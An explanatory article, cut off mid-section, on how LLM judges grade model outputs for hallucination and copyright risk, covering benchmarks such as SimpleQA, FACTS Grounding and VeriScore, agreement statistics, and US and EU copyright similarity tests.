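# LLM judges for hallucination and copyright risk: how they work and how far to trust them

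## What the judges are asked to decide, and how their verdicts are used

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, prompted or trained to grade another model's output against a stated criterion. Developers use judges to compare models, track a product's quality across versions, and flag answers that a person should review. One common criterion is hallucination, or whether the output contains invented or unsupported statements. Another, with much less research behind it, is copyright risk, or whether the output copies expression that belongs to somebody else.

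A single answer can raise both questions. Suppose a reader asks a chatbot about a novel called *The Harbour Ledger* (invented for this example), and the system gives the model the publisher's description to work from. The model replies that Ines, a lighthouse keeper's daughter, forges shipping records to protect her brother, that the author grew up in Halifax, and that the novel won the Booker Prize. It then retells the last chapter, and two sentences of the retelling are the novel's closing lines with one adjective changed. The part about Ines is in the description. The author did grow up in Halifax, but that isn't in the description. The model made up the Booker Prize win.

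To check for hallucination, a developer would give a judge the description and the answer, and ask whether the answer makes any claim that the description does not support, or any that is false. These are different questions, and confusing them causes a good deal of trouble. To check for copyright risk, the judge needs the last chapter itself rather than the description, and the developer asks how closely the answer matches its wording, characters and events.

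### What a judge receives and returns

The simplest judge is a single prompt with blanks to fill in. *Custom LLM as a Judge to Detect Hallucinations with Braintrust* (2024), an OpenAI tutorial for developers, uses a prompt with blanks for a question, an expert's answer and a submitted answer. The prompt tells the judge model, GPT-4o, to compare the factual content of the two answers and ignore style, grammar and punctuation. The tutorial tries three kinds of reply: a rating from 1 to 10, a rating with written reasons, and a choice among five categories. In these categories, the submission contains less than the expert's answer, contains more, has the same details, conflicts with it, or differs only in ways that do not matter. A lookup table then converts the chosen category into a score between 0 and 1.

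The written reasons helped mainly with diagnosis. GPT-4o had fabricated 270 test answers on request, so all of them deserved the lowest score. On a measure of closeness to that score, the rater that gave only a score reached 95.35%, and the rater that also gave reasons reached 92.10%. But the reasons let a developer see that the rater was giving fabrications partial credit.

Other judges give simpler or more structured verdicts. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) has its judges return a label of 0 or 1 and a confidence between 0 and 1, and forbids any reasoning in the reply. For copyright, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) gives the judge a source text, a second text and a list of features to compare. The judge picks one of five grades, from clearly different to near-identical,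 and justifies the choice.

The reference a judge is given matters as much as its instructions. Without one, the judge can rely only on its training, which may not have covered the claim it is checking. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes how staff at the company Mozilla.ai ran into this problem when they tested automated checks in English and Farsi. A checker cannot tell from an answer's text alone whether a named charity exists or a law is still in force, yet the text-only checks often approved answers that made such claims.

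Simple string comparison costs less than using a model as a judge, but it fails on paraphrase. OpenAI's tutorial gives the example of a shop whose policy is "You can return items within 30 days of purchase" and a bot that leaves off the last two words. A count of changed characters would mark the bot's answer wrong, although no customer would. People handle such cases easily, but there are never enough people to check them all. Scharrenberg and Sun write that legal experts or trained annotators can catch subtle similarities between texts, but work too slowly and cost too much to evaluate a live system continuously. The shortage also affects research on judges. Valjakka and colleagues had one annotator label 900 short answers and a second label only 300 of them, and they mention a limited annotation budget.

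### Unsupported is not the same as false

The word "hallucination" covers two criteria. Faithfulness requires that a given document or reference answer support every claim. Factual correctness requires that no claim be false, whether or not the reference mentions it. Valjakka and colleagues write both as rules that flag an answer. With R for the reference and c for any single claim in the answer, the rules come to this:

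- Faithfulness: flag the answer if, for at least one c, R does not provide sufficient evidence for c.
- Factual correctness: flag the answer if, for at least one c, R contradicts c, or c is a specific checkable claim (a date, a name, a number) and c is false.

The two rules differ when R doesn't address a claim. Under faithfulness, that is enough to flag the claim, but under factual correctness someone has to check whether it is true. The summary of *The Harbour Ledger* shows how the rules can give different verdicts, especially if we add a claim in which the model repeats a wrong publication year from the publisher's description.

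| Claim in the answer | In the description? | True? | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines forges shipping records | Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| The author grew up in Halifax | No | Yes | Flag | Pass |
| The novel won the Booker Prize | No | No | Flag | Flag |
| The novel came out in 2019 (really 2020) | Yes | No | Pass | Flag |

Cases like the Halifax row cause most of the practical trouble. Benchmark reference answers are often only a few words long, so almost any elaboration goes beyond them, and a judge applying the faithfulness rule will flag true elaborations as hallucinations. Valjakka and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. The wrong year is harder to notice. The human annotators in that study consulted outside sources only where the reference left a claim open, so they would have missed a mistake in the reference too.

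Both rules are reasonable for some tasks. A summary of a contract should contain only what the contract says, even if an addition would be true, and Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness as the usual target for summarisation and for systems that answer from retrieved documents. It is a poor target for general-knowledge questions. Under either rule, an answer can be useless without counting as a hallucination. In Valjakka and colleagues' annotation guide, the reference answer to a question about the capital of France is "Paris". The guide counts "Paris, founded in 1887" as a hallucination because the date is wrong, but does not count "I am not sure" as one.

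Developers sometimes choose between the rules in a line of code that few readers of the final score will see. OpenAI's tutorial follows the faithfulness rule, giving zero to a submission that fully agrees with the expert but adds detail, just as it does to one that contradicts the expert. It also gives half marks to a correct answer that leaves something out. An omission is not a hallucination in either sense, so the score measures completeness as well as invention.

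### The law behind the copyright question

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something and leaves the ideas and facts free for everyone. The U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* denies protection to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation". The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, also excludes facts, such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory. So anyone may write that *The Harbour Ledger* came out in 2020, or write a different novel about a forger in a lighthouse, but copyright can protect the wording of the book's closing lines.

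Copying the two sentences with one adjective changed is literal copying, the exact or almost exact reproduction of a work's wording. Copying can also be non-literal, when a text takes a work's characters, plot or other expression and puts them in different words. How much non-literal copying the law prohibits depends on the work. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) explains the American distinction between thin and thick protection. A news article that mostly reports facts gets thin protection, so only near-identical copying infringes. A novel with developed characters gets thick protection, so even a thorough rewording may infringe if it keeps the distinctive characters, relationships or narrative structure. The paper gives the example of a rephrased synopsis, which is unlikely to infringe if the source is a news article but might if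 it is a novel. The retelling of the last chapter could therefore be a risk even without the two borrowed sentences.

American courts ask whether the alleged copier had access to the original and whether the two works are substantially similar in their protected parts. The Ninth Circuit's *17.19 Substantial Similarity* sets out that court's two-stage test for substantial similarity. The extrinsic test is an objective comparison of specific expressive elements, with help from expert witnesses, and the trial judge can end the case at this stage. If the claim survives, a jury applies the intrinsic test by deciding whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the works substantially similar in "total concept and feel". Expert testimony is inappropriate at that stage.

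Under European Union law, a national court must determine whether the later object recognisably reproduces creative elements of the protected work, according to *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on two furniture disputes. Whether the two objects create the same overall visual impression is irrelevant. A Californian jury therefore considers something close to what EU courts must disregard, at least in furniture cases. Scharrenberg and Sun also use the phrase "substantial similarity" for EU law, so two LLM judges said to assess it may be applying different tests.

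The law excuses some copying, so similarity alone does not decide a case. American courts apply fair use, an open-ended standard that weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, in which the Supreme Court sided with a parody because it transformed the original and did little harm to its market. The EU instead has a list of exceptions in *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001), which lets member states permit quotation for purposes such as criticism or review, normally with the source and author named and only to the extent the purpose requires. It also lets them permit caricature, parody and pastiche. Courts still have to interpret these exceptions, and the EU's highest court first defined pastiche only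 in April 2026, as a creation that evokes an existing work, remains recognisably different from it, and enters into a recognisable artistic dialogue with it (European Commission IP Helpdesk, *CJEU Grand Chamber rules on music sampling and pastiche*, 2026).

A judge model can compare two texts, but it cannot determine from them alone whether the model that wrote one had access to the other, or how the copy would affect sales of the original. The standard for comparison is also unsettled, because, as Wei and colleagues point out, substantial similarity is hard to define algorithmically and courts apply their tests for it inconsistently. Haviv and colleagues accordingly advise developers to treat benchmark results as signals for mitigation, not as findings of infringement. A copyright judge's "high" is best read as a sign that a lawyer might want to look at the output.

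### Counting a verdict and acting on it

Developers either count verdicts or use them to decide what the user sees. According to hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?*, an entry in an engineering FAQ, evaluators usually run after the response has been sent. Developers use their verdicts for dashboards, regression tests and work on the model, and the original answer is left unchanged. Guardrails run between the model and the user, and when one triggers, the system can redact the response, refuse, or generate another. A "blocker" is a check whose verdict stops, withholds or rewrites an output before the user sees it. The term is narrower than "guardrail", which can also cover checks on what the user types.

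In practice, a guardrail has to run faster than an evaluator. According to the FAQ, a guardrail typically has a few milliseconds, enough for pattern matching, lists of forbidden words or a small classifier. An LLM judge is usually too slow, though it might work as a second stage that checks only borderline cases. A companion entry, hamel.dev's *Can my evaluators also be used to automatically fix or correct outputs*, gives two considerations for using an evaluator as a guardrail: whether it is fast and cheap enough, and how often it errs.

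The same error has different consequences for different people in the two roles. Suppose a judge wrongly flags the Halifax claim. If its verdicts feed a monthly hallucination rate, the rate rises slightly. The developer can have people label a sample of the outputs, learn how often the judge errs in each direction, and correct the rate. But if the judge is used as a blocker, a reader never receives a good summary, and correcting the average doesn't help that reader. The FAQ treats a guardrail's false positives as production bugs because users see them. If a blocker errs in the other direction, the invented Booker Prize reaches someone who may repeat it, or the novel's closing lines reach the public.

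The effect of a judge's errors depends on how the developer uses its verdicts. When the verdicts are used to rank two models, errors that affect both equally may not change the order, but a judge that flags true elaborations will lower the ranking of whichever model writes longer answers. When the verdicts are used to fill a review queue, a false positive takes a reviewer a few minutes to dismiss, but a missed problem never reaches a reviewer, so a queue with few false positives is not evidence that the judge catches most problems.

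### Measuring the errors

Measuring how often a judge errs requires a set of outputs with trusted labels. Suppose a careful person has checked 100 book summaries for false claims, and an LLM judge has graded the same summaries for factual correctness. "Positive" means "flagged as a problem", so a false positive is an acceptable summary that the judge flags, and a false negative is a problematic summary that it fails to flag.

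| | False claim present | No false claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 16 true positives | 8 false positives | 24 |
| Judge does not flag | 4 false negatives | 72 true negatives | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Most of the usual measures are ratios of cells in this table.

| Measure | What it is | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | True share of outputs with the problem | 20/100 = 20% |
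| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that are real problems | 16/24 = 67% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of real problems that the judge flags | 16/20 = 80% |
| Specificity | Share of acceptable outputs that the judge leaves unflagged | 72/80 = 90% |
| Observed agreement | Share of outputs on which judge and human agree | 88/100 = 88% |

Some researchers report the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity (10% here), and the false-negative rate, which is 1 minus recall (20% here). The judge would flag 24% of summaries as containing a false claim, although only 20% contain one, because its 8 false alarms outnumber its 4 misses.

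No single ratio is reliable on its own. OpenAI's 270 test answers were all fabrications, so a judge that gave every answer a zero would have scored 100% on them. A judge that never flags anything can also have high observed agreement. It would agree with the human on 80 of the 100 summaries, because those 80 are fine.

Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It measures agreement after subtracting what two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags:

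kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge flags 24% of the summaries and the human 20%. If their choices were independent, both would flag a summary 0.24 × 0.20 = 4.8% of the time and both would leave it unflagged 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.6%. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or about 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0, which the judge that never flags gets, means agreement no better than chance.

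Precision and kappa both change with the base rate, even when the judge stays the same. If recall remains 80% and specificity 90%, but only 20 summaries in 1,000 contain a false claim, the judge catches 16 of the 20 and also flags 98 of the 980 good ones. Precision drops from 67% to 14%, and kappa from 0.65 to about 0.21. This is awkward but manageable for a developer estimating a rate. If the same judge were used to block summaries, it would withhold 114, 98 of them with nothing wrong. Precision measured on a test set full of hallucinations is therefore a poor guide to precision in a product where they are rare.

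All these measures treat the human label as the truth, but humans also disagree. Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to 271 of 300 answers (90.3% observed agreement), with a kappa of 0.808. A judge's kappa on similar material can be compared with this figure, since a judge can hardly be expected to agree with one annotator much better than a second annotator does.

A high kappa also doesn't establish validity, which is whether the raters measured the right thing. Valjakka and colleagues warn that agreement among raters who all apply the faithfulness rule does not establish that their labels measure factual correctness. Two people told to flag everything missing from the publisher's description would both flag the claim that the author grew up in Halifax, even though it is true.

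## How hallucination judges reach a verdict

A hallucination judge can only check an answer against the evidence its developer supplies, and sometimes the developer supplies none. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) describes judges that receive just a question and an answer and estimate whether the answer is right. In one version the judge replies "incorrect", "uncertain" or "correct", and software converts the reply to 0, 0.5 or 1. Such a judge works on any question, but some developers use the same model to write the answer and to grade it. If that model picked up a mistake in training, it will probably repeat the mistake in its answer and then miss it when grading.

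Most judges get something to check against, such as a reference answer, a document, search results, or a list of facts that people wrote in advance. The choice affects when a developer can use the judge. Bouchard and Chauhan note that comparisons with a known right answer mostly happen before a product launches. Nobody has written down the right answer to a live user's question, but a comparison with a source document can run while the product is in use.

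### Grading a short answer against a reference

Short answers are the easiest to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI designed to be easy to grade. Each question must have one indisputable answer that won't change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" doesn't qualify because "Chicago" and "the law firm" are both right, so an annotator would have to write "which city" or "which company" instead of "where". One human annotator wrote each question and its answer, a second answered it independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

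The judge, a prompted ChatGPT model, compares the submitted answer with the reference answer and picks one of three grades:

- Correct: the answer fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it.
- Incorrect: the answer contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge.
- Not attempted: the answer does not fully give the reference answer, but does not contradict it either.

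One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored counts as "incorrect", no matter how tentative the addition is. An answer that tells the user to look it up online counts as "not attempted".

The third grade separates refusals from hallucinations, but developers still have to decide how heavily to penalize a refusal. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions a model got right and the share it got right among those it attempted, then combine the two in an F-score, the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower number. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking, as it did in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of benchmarks from Google that graded short answers in much the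 same way. OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% of all questions right and GPT-5 got 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer 13.3% of the time, against 1.9% for o3. On the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 was right 64.3% of the time and o3 58.2%.

Wei and colleagues show that the F-score can also reward guessing, because a model scoring below 50% raises its score by guessing whenever it is at least half sure. Their alternative gives one point for a right answer, zero for a refusal, and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of nine points, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempts right, and none of the models they tested did.

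The reference answer is the judge's only evidence, so a faulty reference produces faulty grades. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions, examined the disagreements, and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is flawed. Some questions were ambiguous, and reputable sources disagreed on the answers to others, such as when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

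Under the original definitions, an answer can also contain the reference answer, add an invented detail about something else, and still count as correct. Some newer prompts try to prevent this. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's parameters, grades SimpleQA answers with a prompt that marks an answer incorrect if it "adds a false claim". But the judge still receives only the question, the reference answer and the submitted answer, so it has to recognise the false claim from memory. The same prompt marks incomplete answers as incorrect, where the original would often have marked them as not attempted. SimpleQA results from different papers can therefore measure slightly different things.

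The design is still in everyday use. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, used the official SimpleQA prompt with GPT-4o as the judge. Cheng and colleagues added a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the judge cannot tell whether two answers match, and averaged three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each answer. These methods don't help grade answers that run to several paragraphs. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that is accurate in short answers is also accurate in long ones.

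### Checking a long answer against a document

A long answer seldom has a single correct version to compare it with, but it may have a source to check it against. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark that gives a model a document, a request about it, and an instruction to answer only from the document. The benchmark has 1,719 prompts, half of them private. The documents average about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and run up to 32,000.

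In the first version, three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) graded each answer as follows:

1. Each judge lists the instructions in the user's request, ranks them by importance, and checks whether the answer meets them. If all three judges find major issues, the answer is ineligible and counts as inaccurate.
2. Each judge decides whether the prompt and its document support every claim that needs support. One ungrounded claim fails the whole answer.
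3. The benchmark takes the share of answers that each judge passed and averages the three shares.

Step 1 exists because a model can avoid ungrounded claims by saying almost nothing. Suppose a user uploads a company's financial report and asks why revenue fell in the third quarter. One of the paper's examples of an ineligible answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports that sentence, but the sentence doesn't explain why revenue fell. Without the first step, a developer could raise a model's leaderboard rank by training it to be vague. Disqualifying ineligible answers lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash out of first place. The step removes only the worst cases, because an answer stays eligible if even one judge accepts it.

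For step 2, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts and chose one for each judge. Under the prompt they chose for Gemini and GPT-4o, the judge labels each sentence of the answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory, or not in need of support. The last label covers opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers. The judge must quote the passage that supports or contradicts a sentence, and may use outside knowledge only where it is trivial. In the prompt's example, the document says that apples are red and bananas are yellow, so "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, even if it is true.

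Averaging over several judges is a precaution against self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output above that of other models. If two judges pass an answer and one fails it, the answer adds two thirds of a point to the total, rather than the full point it would add under a majority vote.

The one-claim rule penalizes long answers. Suppose a model grounds 99% of its claims and its errors fall at random. An answer with 10 claims then passes about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power), and an answer with 40 claims passes about 67% of the time. Two models with the same error rate per claim can therefore get quite different scores because one writes longer answers. The rule also gives an answer with one error the same verdict as an answer that is entirely invented. Because the test measures faithfulness to the document, a model that repeats an error in the document passes.

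The FACTS Leaderboard includes a second version of the benchmark. Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts for the models under test but replaced the three judges with two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the judges' instructions. They chose this combination by comparing candidate judges with human ratings of 320 answers. GPT-5 passed far fewer of those answers with the new instructions than with the old ones. The two judges also decide which answers are ineligible.

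The best score was 83.6% under version 1 and 74.2%, from a newer model, under version 2. No model appears in both papers' tables, so we can't tell from the published results how much of the difference comes from the judges and how much from the models. Putting the two sets of scores on the same chart would be a mistake.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Claim-level verification checks each claim in an answer separately and reports how many are supported. A single pass or fail for a 40-claim answer would lose most of that information. Much of the current work builds on *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which tested the method on model-written biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so even a single sentence was often too large a unit to label true or false.

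The automated version works like this:

1. A language model splits the answer into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. The biographies had 26 to 41 of them on average.
2. A search component retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact.
3. A judge model reads the passages and the fact, followed by the question "True or False?"
4. The score is the share of facts that the judge marks as supported.

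If an answer y contains T claims and the source C supports S of them, the formula is

f(y) = S / T

or, written out over the set A of claims in the answer,

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every claim a in A

where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if not. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answered. Prompts it declined don't count.

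Min and colleagues say this method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. Medical advice would be harder, because a wrong dose and a wrong year of publication would count equally.

The formula also depends on what counts as a claim. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which followed in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and was aimed at topics other than biography. According to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), SAFE extracts claims with a prompt almost identical to FActScore's, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, checks whether it is relevant, and then searches for evidence. The rewriting is needed because a search for "His notable film credits include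 The Game" won't find much unless "his" is replaced with a name.

Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted nearly everything as a claim, including "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". It also split one remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place." When every claim has equal weight, such overlaps let one fact count several times. VeriScore, their replacement, extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, fiction and opinion. It fills in names from neighbouring sentences, so it needs no separate rewriting step. It then checks each claim against up to ten search results.

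In all of these systems, "unsupported" covers much more than "false". Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and left 135 undecided, often because no result mentioned some part of the claim. VeriScore counts both the contradicted and undecided claims as unsupported, though only 9 of those 144 claims (about 6%) had evidence against them. Min and colleagues had the same problem with Wikipedia. Their annotators rejected a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul* because Arbore's page doesn't mention it, although the page on *Românul* does. A claim-level score of 60% supported therefore doesn't mean that 40% of the output is false.

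The share of supported claims has the same weakness as grounding without an eligibility check, in that a short and safe answer does well. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England whose facts are mostly right, but which leaves out how Mary returned to the line of succession and became queen. SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine the share with a measure of quantity:

- P = S / T, the share of claims supported
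- R = min(S / K, 1), where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for quantity
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that models make on that type of task. With K at 20, an answer with three claims, all supported, gets P = 1 and R = 0.15, for a score of 0.26. An answer with 40 claims, 24 of them supported, gets P = 0.6 and R = 1, for a score of 0.75. The second answer scores much higher despite its 16 unsupported claims. That may suit someone who wants informative answers, but the score is a poor measure of hallucination, and P should appear next to it.

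VeriScore remains a standard choice in 2026. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 to extract and check claims, and Amatya and colleagues used it to compare five methods of training models to be more factual. Other researchers have tried to make the procedure more efficient. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on VeriScore by training one small model to extract and check all the claims in roughly a single pass. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) checks claims against Wikipedia first and searches Google only for those that Wikipedia doesn't support.

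*EAVer* (2026) gives the whole job to one agent, a model that can decide when to search. The agent splits the answer into claims, rates its confidence in each, and groups them by subject. It then searches only for groups with at least one claim rated medium or low confidence. This saves a lot of searching, but if the agent is confident and wrong about a claim, it may never check that claim against outside evidence.

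Judges have handled irrelevant claims in different ways. Min and colleagues' human annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant and remove it. SAFE automated that check, but Song and colleagues found that it also removed claims worth checking, and VeriScore omitted it. Amatya and colleagues' results suggest that omitting it can inflate scores. When they filtered out claims irrelevant to the prompt, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produces long answers. One training method rewarded a model for supported claims, and 36% of the biographies that model wrote contained irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues also found that changing the evidence source, the value of K or the judge model changed the scores more than any of the training methods did.

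### One answer under three designs

These verdicts can differ widely. Suppose a user asks who forges the shipping records in *The Harbour Ledger*, the invented novel, and the model replies, "Ines forges the shipping records. The author grew up in Halifax. The novel won the Booker Prize. The ending is deeply moving."

The short-answer grader has the reference answer "Ines". The grounding judge has the publisher's description, which mentions Ines and the records but not Halifax or any prize. The claim-level judges search the web and, we'll assume, find a plot summary and an interview about the author's childhood in Halifax. They find no support for the Booker Prize claim because it is false.

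| Sentence | SimpleQA-style grader | FACTS Grounding judge | FActScore-style, every claim | VeriScore-style, verifiable claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines forges the records (in the source) | Matches | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Author grew up in Halifax (true, not in the source) | No effect | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |
| Won the Booker Prize (false) | No effect | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
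| The ending is moving (opinion) | No effect | Needs no support | Unsupported | Not extracted |
| Verdict | Correct | Inaccurate | 2/4 = 50% | 2/3 = 67% |

The judges score the answer 100%, 0%, 50% and 67%, and none of them has made a mistake. If the claim-level judges checked the answer against the publisher's description instead of the web, their scores would drop to 25% and 33%.

If the Booker Prize sentence, the only false one, is deleted, the SimpleQA-style grader still marks the answer correct, and the grounding judge still fails it because of the Halifax claim. Only the claim-level scores change, rising to 67% and 100%. The first two judges therefore wouldn't show a developer that a new version of a model had invented fewer facts in this answer.

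The wording in *Cortex* could change the first column. A judge might detect the false claim and mark the original answer incorrect, but only if it had the list of Booker winners.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of facts, written in advance, that a good answer should contain or at least not contradict. Rubrics suit questions whose answers have definite content but are too long to check against a single reference answer. FACTS Multimodal, another part of the FACTS Leaderboard, uses rubrics for roughly 1,500 questions about images. Human annotators list the relevant facts for each question and mark which are essential.

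The judge then gives two verdicts. For coverage, it checks which essential facts appear in the answer. For contradiction, it checks whether anything in the answer conflicts with the rubric (including the non-essential facts), with common knowledge, or with the image. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both.

In one example, the task was to describe a mural of the letters A to I. A model's answer covered all four essential facts, including the yellow H and I that spell "hi". It failed because it described the artist's signature as white text inside the mural, while according to a non-essential fact in the rubric, the name is in black below it. In another example, a model identified a Mexican locomotive correctly but gave the wrong year for its introduction, so it covered one of two essential facts and contradicted the other.

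Separate verdicts show what kind of mistakes a model makes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had similar overall accuracy, at 46.9% and 44.1%. Gemini more often included what the question needed, passing the coverage check on 67.7% of questions compared with 59.9% for GPT-5. GPT-5 more often avoided saying something wrong, passing the contradiction check on 64.7% compared with 58.8% for Gemini. The coverage check may be more lenient than it sounds, because when Cheng and colleagues tested the judge, they converted the percentage of essential facts covered into a yes or no at a threshold of one half.

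Rubrics are poor at catching invented details that their writers didn't foresee. If the answer about the mural had added that a local bank paid for it, nothing in the rubric would have contradicted that, and probably nothing in the image or common knowledge would have either. Some rubric judges ignore additions entirely. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long videos, has its judge mark only whether an answer asserts, contradicts or omits each claim in the rubric. Its scores measure how well a model understood the video, but an answer with several invented scenes could still score perfectly if none contradicted a listed claim.

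An error in the rubric matters more than an error in a single grade, because it affects every model's score. *LF-VideoQA* uses a model to check each rubric claim against the screenplay and reject any that are doubtful. The paper drops a question if too few of the claims needed for a complete answer remain.

### Trained classifiers and annotated examples

All the judges described so far rely on a prompt to explain what counts as a hallucination. Developers can also train a judge on labelled examples. The best-known judge of this kind is probably the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), made by the company Vectara. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the open version, which has only 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Large language models have many billions. Vectara keeps most details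 of the training confidential.

HHEM compares a summary with the article it came from and returns a score between 0 and 1. Vectara uses a commercial version of HHEM for a public leaderboard. Each model summarises the same set of articles, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The leaderboard that Tamber and colleagues describe also counted answers of five words or fewer as refusals.

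Because HHEM is so small, it is a more natural candidate for a blocker than a panel of three large models. But a developer cannot tell from a score of 0.31 which sentence was the problem.

FaithJudge uses human labels differently, by putting them in the prompt of a large language model. Tamber and colleagues introduced it because they found existing detectors unreliable. Some of the labels come from FaithBench, a collection of 75 articles with ten summaries each, all by different models. Annotators marked the hallucinated passages and sorted them into three kinds. "Unwanted" passages contradict the article or lack support. "Benign" passages are absent from the article but agree with general knowledge, and might include the claim about Halifax. "Questionable" passages are unclear. Most of the sources on the FaithJudge leaderboard, 439 of 511, come from a second collection, RAGTruth, in which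 people annotated the output of six models on three tasks: summarising articles, answering questions from given passages, and describing businesses from structured data.

When FaithJudge grades a new summary, its judge model (o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort) receives the article, earlier summaries of it, and the annotators' marks on those summaries. If annotators marked a wrong date in two earlier summaries, for example, the judge can check whether the new one repeats the error. Tamber and colleagues found that giving the judge more annotated summaries made it flag more hallucinations. Their leaderboard also counts invalid answers, such as a reply that doesn't really summarise the article, as hallucinations.

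FaithJudge only works on sources for which people have already annotated some answers. This is fine for a leaderboard, which counts how often each model hallucinates on the same sources, but a company can't use FaithJudge to block hallucinated summaries of documents that customers have just uploaded.

Neither HHEM nor FaithJudge handles a model that simply copies well. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a system that repeats some or all of the article would technically avoid hallucinations. Copying would also pass any other strict faithfulness test, because a document always supports its own sentences. If the article is under copyright, the answer that is safest by this standard may also carry the most copyright risk.

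## How copyright-risk evaluators reach a verdict

A copyright evaluator looks for close similarity to a source, which a hallucination judge rewards. Detecting exact copying doesn't require a language model, because software can count the words an output shares with the original. Language models become useful when an output retells a work in new words. Few evaluators handle such cases, and each covers a narrow field, such as novels or pictures.

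### Counting shared words

Suppose *The Harbour Ledger*, the invented novel, contains this passage:

> Ines lit the lamp an hour early. She opened the ledger, scraped away the name of her brother's ship, and wrote in that of a ship that had sunk the winter before. When the harbourmaster knocked, she blew on the ink and called out that the door was stuck.

A user asks a model for an original story about a lighthouse, and the model writes:

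> Marta had already lit the great light before dusk. By its glow she erased her brother's boat from the register and wrote in one lost at sea the year before. The port official knocked. Marta blew on the fresh entry to dry it and shouted that the latch was jammed.

Each text has 50 words. The model has kept the events in order and changed the heroine's name and nearly all the wording.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, used six overlap measures to test a method that stops a model from reciting novels. The method keeps the model's word choices close to those of a second, "safe" model, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The six measures are:

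- ROUGE-1: how many single words the two texts share, in any order.
- ROUGE-L: the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.
- Word-level longest common substring: the longest unbroken run of identical words.
- Character-level longest common substring: the same for letters, spaces and punctuation.
- Accumulated common substrings: the total length of all unbroken shared runs of at least six words.
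- MinHash: an estimate of the share of three-word sequences that the texts have in common.

Both ROUGE measures convert a count into a score between 0 and 1. If L is the number of shared words (for ROUGE-1) or the length of the longest shared series (for ROUGE-L), and the texts have m and n words, then

score = 2L / (m + n)

MinHash estimates a ratio known as Jaccard similarity. With A and B as the sets of three-word sequences in the two texts,

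J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

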